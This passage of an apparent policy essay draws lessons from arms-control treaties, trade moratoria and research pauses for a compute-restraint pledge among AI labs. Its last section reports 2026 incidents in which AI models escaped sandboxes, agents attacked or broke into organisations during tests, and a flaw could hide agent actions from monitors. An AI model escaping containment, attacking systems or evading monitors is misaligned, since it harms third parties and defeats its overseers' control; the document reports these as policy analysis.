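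The Washington Naval Treaty had a fixed first term, to 31 December 1936, and would continue by default after that. Any party could end it for all of them, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan, which wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States, gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936.

So the other navies had two years' warning, and everyone used the time to prepare. Japan was already designing the Yamato class, whose ships displaced around 64,000 tons, nearly twice the limit. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. They were its first in 14 years. The United States and Japan followed before the end of the year. This is one of the clearest historical examples of overhang, although rearmament in Europe and Japan's war in China would have pushed the navies towards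 building anyway. Notice gave Japan's rivals time to respond but did nothing to keep Japan in the treaty. A lab that hears of a rival's exit two months ahead would be in much the same position as those rivals.

Navies were getting around the Washington Naval Treaty long before it ended. It limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and navies spent the 1920s building cruisers up to the size limit, until another treaty capped the total in 1930. Labs under a cap on the size of each training run could similarly do many runs just below the cap.

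### An escalator in place of an exit

Japan withdrew from the next naval conference in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without it that March. They kept the 35,000-ton limit, reduced the maximum gun caliber from 16 inches to 14, and added two release clauses.

One clause would automatically raise the gun limit from 14 inches back to 16 if any of the Washington powers had not accepted the lower limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it. Britain, in a hurry to build, had already ordered 14-inch guns and had to keep them, while the United States had waited and gave its new ships 16-inch guns. Britain ended up with the weaker ships because it acted first on the stricter limit. A lab that designs its next model around a limit its rivals have yet to accept could face a similar disadvantage.

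The other was the *escalator clause*. If an outside power built ships above the limits, a party could exceed them too, but only as far as it thought necessary. It first had to tell the others its plans and consult them for three months. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan for assurances about its shipbuilding, and Japan refused. The three governments invoked the clause at the end of March, and on 30 June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

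The escalator clause kept a common limit among the remaining parties for another year, until war broke out in Europe, whereas a plain release clause would have freed each navy to build whatever it liked. The governments invoked it without proof, treating Japan's silence as reason enough. In a compute pledge, an outsider's refusal to report its largest run could similarly raise the ceiling by a set amount, after consultation, and leave the rest of the pledge intact. However, the new limit of 45,000 tons was still far below what Japan was building. An escalator based on guesswork can easily set the limit too low, which leaves the parties bound by it and at a disadvantage to the outsider.

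### A decision date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states may keep nuclear weapons and all others promise not to acquire them. The treaty could take effect only after Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other states had ratified it. It took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which the parties were to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

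Both options extended the treaty, so nobody had reason to prepare for a sudden end, and a minority could not bring one about. In May 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent without a vote. The states without nuclear weapons still had something to bargain with, and they obtained regular reviews, a set of disarmament principles and a promise to complete the test ban by 1996.

No countries rushed to get nuclear weapons around the 1995 deadline. In the preceding years South Africa had dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined and agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on their soil. But the weaker parties lost their bargaining power when the deadline was removed. The 1995 principles called on the nuclear powers to show the utmost restraint in testing, and China tested a weapon four days later. The reviews of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without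 an agreed final document. Making a pledge permanent removes the last-day problem described in the formal models, but it also removes the occasion for weaker parties to ask for something.

### New START and the warheads in storage

New START capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each. Its ten-year term began in 2011. The two governments extended it by five years in early February 2021, days before it expired, according to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative). The treaty allowed only one extension, so keeping the limits after 5 February 2026 would require a new agreement.

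In September 2025, Russia proposed that both sides keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification, according to *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists. President Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired without a formal American answer. The administration wanted a better agreement that would cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia then said it would keep to the limits on its own, "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

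Six months later there were no talks, Russia's moratorium was still in place, and the arms control advocate Daryl Kimball knew of no American breach, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen in November, but Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, found nothing concrete beyond a pledge to hold dialogues on reducing nuclear risks.

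This expiry has not yet produced a visible jump in deployed warheads, despite a large unused capacity to carry them. America's 400 deployed land-based missiles were designed for three warheads each but carry one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. Filling them would in principle add 800 warheads, about half the old limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that each of the 14 missile submarines carries 20 missiles instead of its original 24, which leaves another 56 empty tubes. The general in charge said before expiry that his forces were ready to load more if ordered. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could load its missiles faster if a race began. Fear of starting a race that Russia might win is probably part of why the United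 States left its missiles as they were.

It is also hard to be sure that they did. Inspections had stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and FAS cites an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, estimated that all nuclear states had 4,012 deployed warheads in January 2026, around 100 more than a year before. It attributes the increase mainly to a reassessment of Russian deployments and to new Chinese and Indian ones. When a reassessment can shift the total like this, outside observers would not be able to detect a small breach. The end of verification may have mattered more than the legal expiry of New START's limits, which came years later.

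### Eleven renewals and a lapse

WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, e-books and streamed films. The promise was temporary, and they renewed it 11 times in 27 years, usually for two years at a time (Ambey 2026, *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*). Each renewal required consensus, so any of the 166 members could block it.

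The twelfth renewal failed at a conference in Cameroon in March 2026. The American account, USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), says 164 members had agreed to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. Delegates who spoke to the Third World Network, a group critical of such trade rules, blamed the United States for demanding a permanent ban. Business Standard's *India must revisit stance on ecom moratorium at WTO after MC14* says the talks collapsed over the length of the extension and over unrelated issues, particularly agriculture. Whichever account is right, the moratorium lapsed even though nearly everyone involved was willing to extend it for some period.

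The 11 successes help correct the renewal arithmetic in the formal models, which assumed that each lab votes independently. If each WTO member had independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, members would have reached consensus only 19 percent of the time, and 11 renewals in a row would have been practically impossible. In practice, members bargain until the last objector gives way. Five labs under a unanimity rule would therefore probably renew more often than the 59 percent calculated earlier. But they would also bring their other disputes into the negotiations, and eventually a renewal would fail because the concessions demanded were too great.

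By July, Ambey found little sign that countries were rushing to impose duties. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and others promised to keep charging one another no duties, according to Business Standard. By May, 60 members had accepted a separate agreement that bans them permanently, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In October, the WTO's General Council ended a two-day meeting without reviving the lapsed moratorium, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026). When consensus failed, the willing members could turn to agreements among themselves. A compute pledge could provide for this in advance by letting any group that still meets the entry threshold continue without the objectors.

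Ambey also quotes an Indian software association, which complained that two-year terms were too short for planning investments and said about six years would have been better. AI companies order chips and power well ahead, so they may make the same complaint about six-month terms. The argument for short terms is the damage a hidden breach can do, which customs officials did not have to worry about.

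### Depth against participation

These agreements required unequal sacrifices. In 1993 the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaties, and that breaches usually come from unclear terms or a lack of means rather than a decision to cheat. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high because states mostly sign treaties that require little they would not have done anyway. They called the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it the treaty's *depth*. A deep treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger enforcement. A record of compliance with shallow treaties therefore cannot show that a deep one would survive.

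Several of the cases fit this pattern. Paris entered into force quickly with almost every country taking part, and each party had written its own obligations. Russia could join Kyoto without cutting anything. The WTO moratorium prohibited a tax that few governments were collecting, which may be why members renewed it 11 times and why its end changed so little. By contrast, the Washington treaty required much more of its parties, and Japan, which wanted a higher ratio, left at the first opportunity.

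The Montreal Protocol is the usual counterexample to the trade-off between a treaty's breadth and its depth. The original text would have halved CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. Within five years the parties had agreed to phase CFCs out almost completely by 1996 in industrialised countries, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with states that stayed outside, so an outsider could not profit by supplying its members. Parties could also tighten existing limits by a qualified majority, without waiting for new ratifications. In 2004 Michael Gilligan argued that the trade-off follows from requiring every member to accept the same limits, and that it largely disappears if members can accept different ones.

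I don't think this refutes Downs and his colleagues, who expected deep cooperation wherever enforcement was strong enough, because trade restrictions are a form of enforcement. CFC substitutes also cost less than many had feared. But the Montreal Protocol does show that a treaty can start with commitments its parties will tolerate and deepen them later, if the original text provides a way to do so.

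The depth of the five-lab pledge can be measured as the gap between the ceiling and the training compute the labs would have used without it. If unrestrained growth slowed enough to nearly close that gap, even perfect compliance would provide very little evidence of whether the labs could keep a harder promise. Labs that publish a record of compliance should therefore also publish an estimate of the compute they would have used without the pledge, though they have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

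### How much nine treaties can tell a company

These nine agreements are well known because something notable happened in them, and they leave out the many treaties that started, ran and expired without attracting attention. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a threshold is to fail or an expiry is to set off a race. Each outcome also has more than one possible explanation. The Paris Agreement, for example, had both a lenient entry rule and lenient obligations, so its quick entry into force does not show which of them mattered. The record since New START and the WTO moratorium expired covers less than a year, which may be too short to show the effects, given that a battleship took several years to build.

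These cases can rule out some general claims. An end date does not always bring a surge, since the WTO's brought none in its first months. A threshold that gives no party a veto at signing can still give one a veto later, for example when the largest party leaves. Drafters can look for mechanisms like this in a new text.

A lab's board can approve a pledge in an afternoon, while states can take years to ratify a treaty. But a lab can also merge, run out of money or lose its research staff to a rival, and the negotiators of 1922 did not have to provide for any of these. The largest difference is in timing. Japan's two years' notice was shorter than the time needed to finish a battleship, but the same notice period would be longer than the whole 18-month pledge. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training run would increase 25-fold over two years. A lab pledge can copy the order of events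 in these treaties, with notice first, then consultation and a limited release, but it would have to fit them into weeks.

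## Moratorium history: acting first and giving notice

Some governments and scientists have stopped a dangerous activity without waiting for a treaty and sought an agreement afterwards. A lab would do the same under a clause for provisional unilateral action.

| Case | Stated term | Condition for continuing | Who could check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear test halt, 1958–61 | One year, then two more months | No Soviet tests | Each side's own instruments | The term expired, restraint continued, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 |
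| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Five months, with several extensions | No US tests | US instruments, and later American scientists near the test site | The Soviet Union resumed after a US test |
| US and Soviet nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | None | None, though each side invited the other to match it | Nobody had a right to inspect | No formal end |
| US test halt from 1992 | Nine months | From late 1996, no foreign tests | Any state with good seismic stations | It outlasted its own conditions |
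| Recombinant-DNA deferral, 1974–75 | Until scientists had assessed the hazards | None | Other scientists | A conference replaced it with safety rules |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | Until the US government had a new policy | None | The funding agency | Case-by-case review replaced it |

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere from 1953 to 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fear of fallout was growing worldwide. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but its decree left it free to resume if the other powers continued. It gave up little by stopping then, because it had just finished what *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (Eisenhower, 1958) called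 "a series of tests of unprecedented intensity". The United States went ahead with the spring tests it had already announced.

That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then promised, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), to stop American testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. He would renew the halt a year at a time, but only if inspectors were at work and broader disarmament talks were making progress.

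The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the offer of a one-year halt in testing meaningless, because a year was "precisely the time required" to prepare the next series of tests. Arkadev (1958) passed his reply to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a similar worry among American officials, that a nine-month halt would look like a rest until the next series was ready. A pause by an AI lab is open to the same criticism if it lasts no longer than the lab needs to prepare its next training run.

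All three powers hurried to test in September and October. The Americans and British stopped on 31 October, when the talks opened, but the Soviet Union tested for a few more days. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the halt "for the time being". The Soviet tests had already ended. If the American release clause had been automatic, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

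In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the halt by two months, to 31 December, because the negotiators needed more time. The Soviet Union answered with an open-ended promise not to test again unless "the Western Powers" did, according to The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). TIME pointed out that Washington now had to choose between the bad publicity of testing first and a halt with no inspection.

On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower let the moratorium's term expire and declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, but promised to announce any resumption in advance (Eisenhower, 1959, *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). He did not say how far in advance, so a single day's notice could have satisfied the promise. American laboratories would meanwhile keep developing weapons. For the next 20 months, the moratorium had no term and no inspectors, and its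 only procedural rule was the promise of notice.

France, which had made no pledge, began testing in February 1960. The Soviet pledge referred to Western powers without naming them, so Moscow could argue that a French test released it from the pledge. In May 1961 Moscow threatened to resume testing if France continued. According to a chronology held by ICAAD, an American negotiator pointed out in Geneva that France did not test again that summer. A pledge among labs could prevent this argument by listing the outsiders whose conduct would release the labs from it.

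The Soviet Union announced on the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, that it would resume nuclear testing. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* shows that American officials knew of the announcement beforehand from intelligence and were already drafting a response. The first explosion came little more than a day later. Herbert Scoville, a CIA scientist, judged that the Soviets had been preparing the logistics since the spring and working on the designs since 1958, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Burr and Montford also cite pressure from the Soviet military and the Berlin crisis.

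The United States tested underground about two weeks later but needed nearly eight months to resume atmospheric tests. In a televised address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), President John F. Kennedy said the country could not simply have kept its test teams ready, because good scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never take place and large laboratories could not wait "on a stand-by basis" for another country to break its word. He vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspection.

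Kennedy counted more than 40 Soviet tests that autumn, while the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives 31. In 1961 and 1962 the two countries together tested more than 200 weapons, nearly as many as the three powers had set off in the atmosphere in the six years before the halt. This surge looks like overhang, since both sides had accumulated designs they could not test during the halt, although the Berlin and Cuban crises would have encouraged testing anyway.

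In January 1963, Kennedy postponed some tests while negotiators met, but refused to accept another "indefinite moratorium" (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans had treated eight to ten inspections a year as enough, and Kennedy would have considered five or six, but Khrushchev offered two or three.

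The moratorium kept the three powers from testing for nearly three years. It failed to produce the comprehensive treaty it was meant to lead to, and it gave the Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, a head start of several months in atmospheric testing. Kennedy said that the Soviet tests alone had not given Moscow nuclear superiority, but he worried about what the Soviets might learn from a second series if the United States made no progress of its own.

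### A Soviet halt that nobody matched

In July 1985 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the anniversary of Hiroshima. Under the text circulated at the United Nations, the halt would last until 1 January 1986 and continue after that if the United States also stopped. President Ronald Reagan declined. According to Papers Past's *Reagan not ready yet*, he said the United States was behind in perfecting its weapons and would join a permanent ban only after catching up. He offered instead to let a Soviet team watch an American test.

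Gorbachev repeatedly extended the halt even though the United States continued testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Ends 8-Month Moratorium* reported that Moscow declared itself free of its commitment in April 1986, after two tests in Nevada. It still did not test, and it renewed the halt after the Chernobyl disaster and again in August. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that by December the Soviet government had counted 24 American tests, four of them unannounced, and complained that it could not show "unilateral restraint indefinitely".

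By December 1986, the Soviet leadership was planning how to end its nuclear test moratorium without losing credit for it. An internal proposal of 8 December, held by the Wilson Center (1986), recommended resuming tests only after the first American test of 1987 and offering to halt again whenever the United States did. The Americans tested in early February, and the Soviets followed on 26 February. A Soviet source quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *End to Soviet test ban* called the Soviet test a "political explosion" aimed mostly at a domestic audience.

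This halt was easier to check than the first one because private American scientists had set up monitoring equipment near the main Soviet test site. Shortly before the February test, the Soviets told them to switch it off for at least three days, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. This let everyone know that a test was coming, although nobody had promised a warning.

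In September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations on testing. By then the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests since its moratorium ended, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. The moratorium may have helped bring about the talks, but it did not stop any known American test in the almost 19 months it lasted. Reagan did not want a ban on the terms available, and a rival's example was unlikely to change his mind.

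### Restraint that rivals did match

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took some strategic weapons off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

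These exchanges removed thousands of weapons from service within about a year. A treaty covering so many small warheads would probably have taken far longer, if only because negotiators would have had to agree how to count and inspect them. But neither side gained any right to verify what the other did. American officials later questioned whether Russia had destroyed everything it had promised to. Russia insisted that it had, and nobody could settle the matter with an inspection.

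The timing helped a great deal. The Soviet Union was breaking up after the failed coup of August 1991, and both governments feared losing control of small, portable warheads in its outlying republics. The end of the Cold War had also made many of the weapons nearly useless to the armies that held them. Each side therefore wanted to cut its own arsenal as well as see the other side cut. An AI company asked to stop training its most valuable product has much less reason of its own to agree.

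Gorbachev included a one-year halt to nuclear testing in his reply, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. Six months later the US Congress attached a halt to a spending bill, which Bush signed. The law prohibited American tests until 1 July 1993, then allowed up to 15 more, mainly to make weapons safer, if the president first reported to Congress. It prohibited all tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country carried one out.

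The law halted all American nuclear tests for a short period, allowed a small number until a final deadline, and then banned testing unless another country tested. The United States never carried out the tests it was allowed. In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the halt on the understanding that other countries would refrain too. When China tested that October, Clinton told his officials to prepare for a possible American test, but he later extended the halt anyway. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which lifted the legal prohibition, but the United States did not resume testing.

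Governments repeatedly continued to hold off on testing after an event that freed them to resume, as Eisenhower did in November 1958, Gorbachev in April 1986 and Clinton in 1993. So a release clause works best if it permits a party to leave but lets it decide at the time whether to do so. Holding off was also easier by the 1990s, because the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and had other ways of maintaining its weapons, so a Chinese or Indian test did little to threaten its position. A lab a few months ahead of its nearest rival does not have that margin of safety.

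### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The signers included several leaders of the field, so they were restraining their own work first. They asked for the delay to last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

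That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people, mostly scientists, agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk, but recommended that laboratories continue to avoid the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976. No inspector enforced the original request, but the field was small, public funders provided most of its money, hardly any companies yet stood to lose money, and anyone who published a forbidden experiment would have exposed themselves.

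The letter's best feature may have been the meeting scheduled for about seven months later, when somebody would have to decide what came next. A later pause in influenza research did less well at setting a time for that decision. In January 2012, 39 scientists announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted a year because governments needed longer to work out their rules.

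In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily. An advisory board and the National Academies were to assess the risks, and the funding would stay frozen until the government adopted a new policy. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH exempted ten of them over the next three years. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such proposals.

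The government was pausing its own spending, so it did not need a voluntary agreement among rivals. The NIH could withhold a grant, which made compliance easy to check, but it had no comparable power over privately funded work or laboratories abroad. Officials exempted some of the stopped work because they considered its purpose urgent, such as developing treatments for MERS. The pause survived because they could do this without lifting it for everything else. If a compute pledge had no procedure for exceptions, signatories with urgent work would be more likely to invoke its release clause.

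### Notice without a limit

Eisenhower's 1959 promise left the United States free to test nuclear weapons as long as it gave notice first. Two later agreements made this kind of notice routine and set how many hours or days in advance it had to be given.

The first is an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988. Each must give the other at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreement does not limit the number of launches. The notice is meant to keep radar crews from mistaking a test for an attack, so a day is enough. Russia promised to continue giving these notices even when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023. A duty to give notice can outlast a limit because giving notice is a small burden.

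A notice must also reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that it had announced weeks before, under separate arrangements. The message never reached the Russian radar operators, who thought the rocket might be a submarine-launched missile. Officers activated Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they realised that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

The Vienna Document requires much more warning. It is a set of politically binding rules on military transparency among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Under the 2011 version, a state must announce certain military activities at least 42 days in advance if they involve 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks, among other thresholds. The state must also invite foreign observers to larger activities. The document limits how often states can hold the largest exercises.

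The Vienna Document's main loophole is the snap exercise. A state that gives its troops no advance warning of an exercise has to notify other states only when it begins. Russia has used this exception for very large exercises, and Western governments have accused it of splitting other exercises into parts small enough to fall below the thresholds. Labs could misuse a similar exception by calling a training run urgent.

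In February 2022 Ukraine used a different part of the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of the Russian forces near its border. Russia did not reply within the required 48 hours, and it invaded later that month. The request could not prevent the attack, but it made Russia's silence a formal failure to answer, which is some help to a government deciding how seriously to take a threat.

Twenty-four hours' notice of a training run would be of little use, since no rival could inspect anything or change its plans in a day. Forty-two days would help a lot more. If the lab that breaks the five-lab pledge in the earlier example had to announce its run 42 days before the start, the others would have about 81 days instead of 39 before the run passed the ceiling, and 138 instead of 96 before the model was finished. A lab that meant to cheat would not announce its run. But if monitors found a large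 unannounced run, they could treat the missing notice as a breach before anyone had shown that the run was over the ceiling.

If labs give notice of training runs without limiting them, a lab that learns of a rival's enormous run six weeks ahead may start its own sooner. The missile agreement avoids this danger because nobody needs to answer a Russian test launch with one of their own. The risk of prompting earlier runs seems a good reason for labs to give the first notices to a third party, which could pass on only as much as the others need.

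### Osgood's ladder of small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a theory of acting first, called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a series of conciliatory steps, explains their purpose and carries them out on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. It invites a response but doesn't demand a particular one. Each step must be easy to verify and small enough that the first side can still defend itself. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. If the other side exploits the restraint, the first side resists just enough to restore the earlier position and then tries again.

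Supporters often cite Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963, in which he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the limited test ban eight weeks later. Burr and Montford's history makes the speech look less decisive. The leaders had already been corresponding in secret, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and the United States had proposed a limited ban several times since 1959. The speech probably helped to close a deal that both governments already wanted.

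The withdrawals of 1991 fit Osgood's theory better, because each side acted publicly and quickly, without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev's 1985 halt followed many of the same rules, but the United States did not halt in return. A defender of Osgood could argue that Gorbachev should have made several small and varied concessions instead of repeating one large one. That may be right, but the theory is hard to test because its supporters can usually blame a failure on the choice of steps.

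The usual objection to acting first is that a rival will take advantage. Kennedy said in 1962 that a country refraining from tests "obviously cannot match the gains" of one that conducts them. The 24 American tests during Gorbachev's halt support him, and so does the Soviet head start of 1961. Kennedy also complained about idle laboratories, but this applies less well to AI, because a lab that delays a training run can use the same chips to serve customers and the same engineers to improve existing products. It could probably restart much faster than the American test programme did.

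Osgood's answer was to keep each step small. In the five-lab example, B's largest run starts at five-sixths the size of A's. If A freezes its run size while B's grows fivefold a year, B catches up after about six weeks. A could therefore offer a delay of a few weeks and still lead when it ended, but a three-month delay would leave B's largest run about a quarter larger than A's. Khrushchev's complaint applies most to the shorter offer, since A may have needed those weeks to prepare. To answer it, A would have to publish a planned start date before announcing the delay, so that the other labs could see what it had given up.

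## What AI companies have promised and done since 2023

AI companies have promised restraint many times since 2023 and practised it a few times, for periods ranging from days to months. This record is the closest thing to a trial of a compute-restraint pledge, but it is weak observational evidence because companies choose when to pause and what to disclose, and most of their pauses have more than one possible explanation.

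### Promises made before 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to step in if the labs did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading lab announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched the AI company xAI that July. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

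Also in July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have outside experts test new models before release, to share information about risks and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The commitments put no limit on training. They covered only models more powerful than those already available and were to last until laws dealt with the same issues.

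At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to define a level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that level. They also agreed to publish the details before the next summit, in February 2025, but several missed the deadline. As written, the promise to stop applies whatever rivals do, but each company sets its own level and decides whether a model has reached it.

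In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had made an odder promise, to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so a rival can't tell in advance when the promise would apply. It would also apply only if OpenAI's directors concluded, despite strong reasons not to, that a competitor was both ahead of them and trustworthy.

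### Policies that let a lab relax if rivals race

In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, Anthropic made a firm promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary safeguards were already in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and commitments that depend more on what rivals do, according to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*. Anthropic argued that if a responsible developer pauses alone, less careful competitors will set the pace. Under the new policy it would still delay a dangerous model while it had a significant lead, but not once it believed that lead was gone.

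The policy applies only to Anthropic, which can end a delay once it judges that a rival has caught up. Amodei thinks American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the policy would seldom require a longer delay than that.

Other companies have similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, admit publicly that it is relaxing its rules, and judge that doing so will not increase the danger much. Google DeepMind also warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them.

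Each of these clauses is easy to defend on its own, since a safeguard does less good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without it. But if several labs have them, one careless lab can lead another to relax its safeguards, which gives the next a reason to follow. The labs' policies don't require them to consult each other first, whereas the 1936 naval treaty required three months of consultation before a country could use its escalator clause.

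### The pauses of August and September 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or temporarily stop frontier development if AI began improving itself too fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, but their request did not commit any company to slowing down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted labs to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

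That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

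The two companies held back at about the same time, but each had its own accident to deal with, and there is no sign that either was responding to an offer from the other.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival labs. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because its latest model was using so much compute. A company short of chips has a commercial reason to train less, so a slowdown alone is weak evidence of its intentions.

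The September pause is better documented. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It blocked internet access, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

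At the unrestrained growth rate in the five-lab example, the largest run grows by about 5 percent in 11 days. The pause therefore had little effect on OpenAI's position relative to its rivals, although it probably improved OpenAI's security a good deal.

OpenAI did not say until 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. A rival that had paused in solidarity and relied on public statements could have lost three weeks. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, had found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

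### Amodei's three steps and the White House Accord

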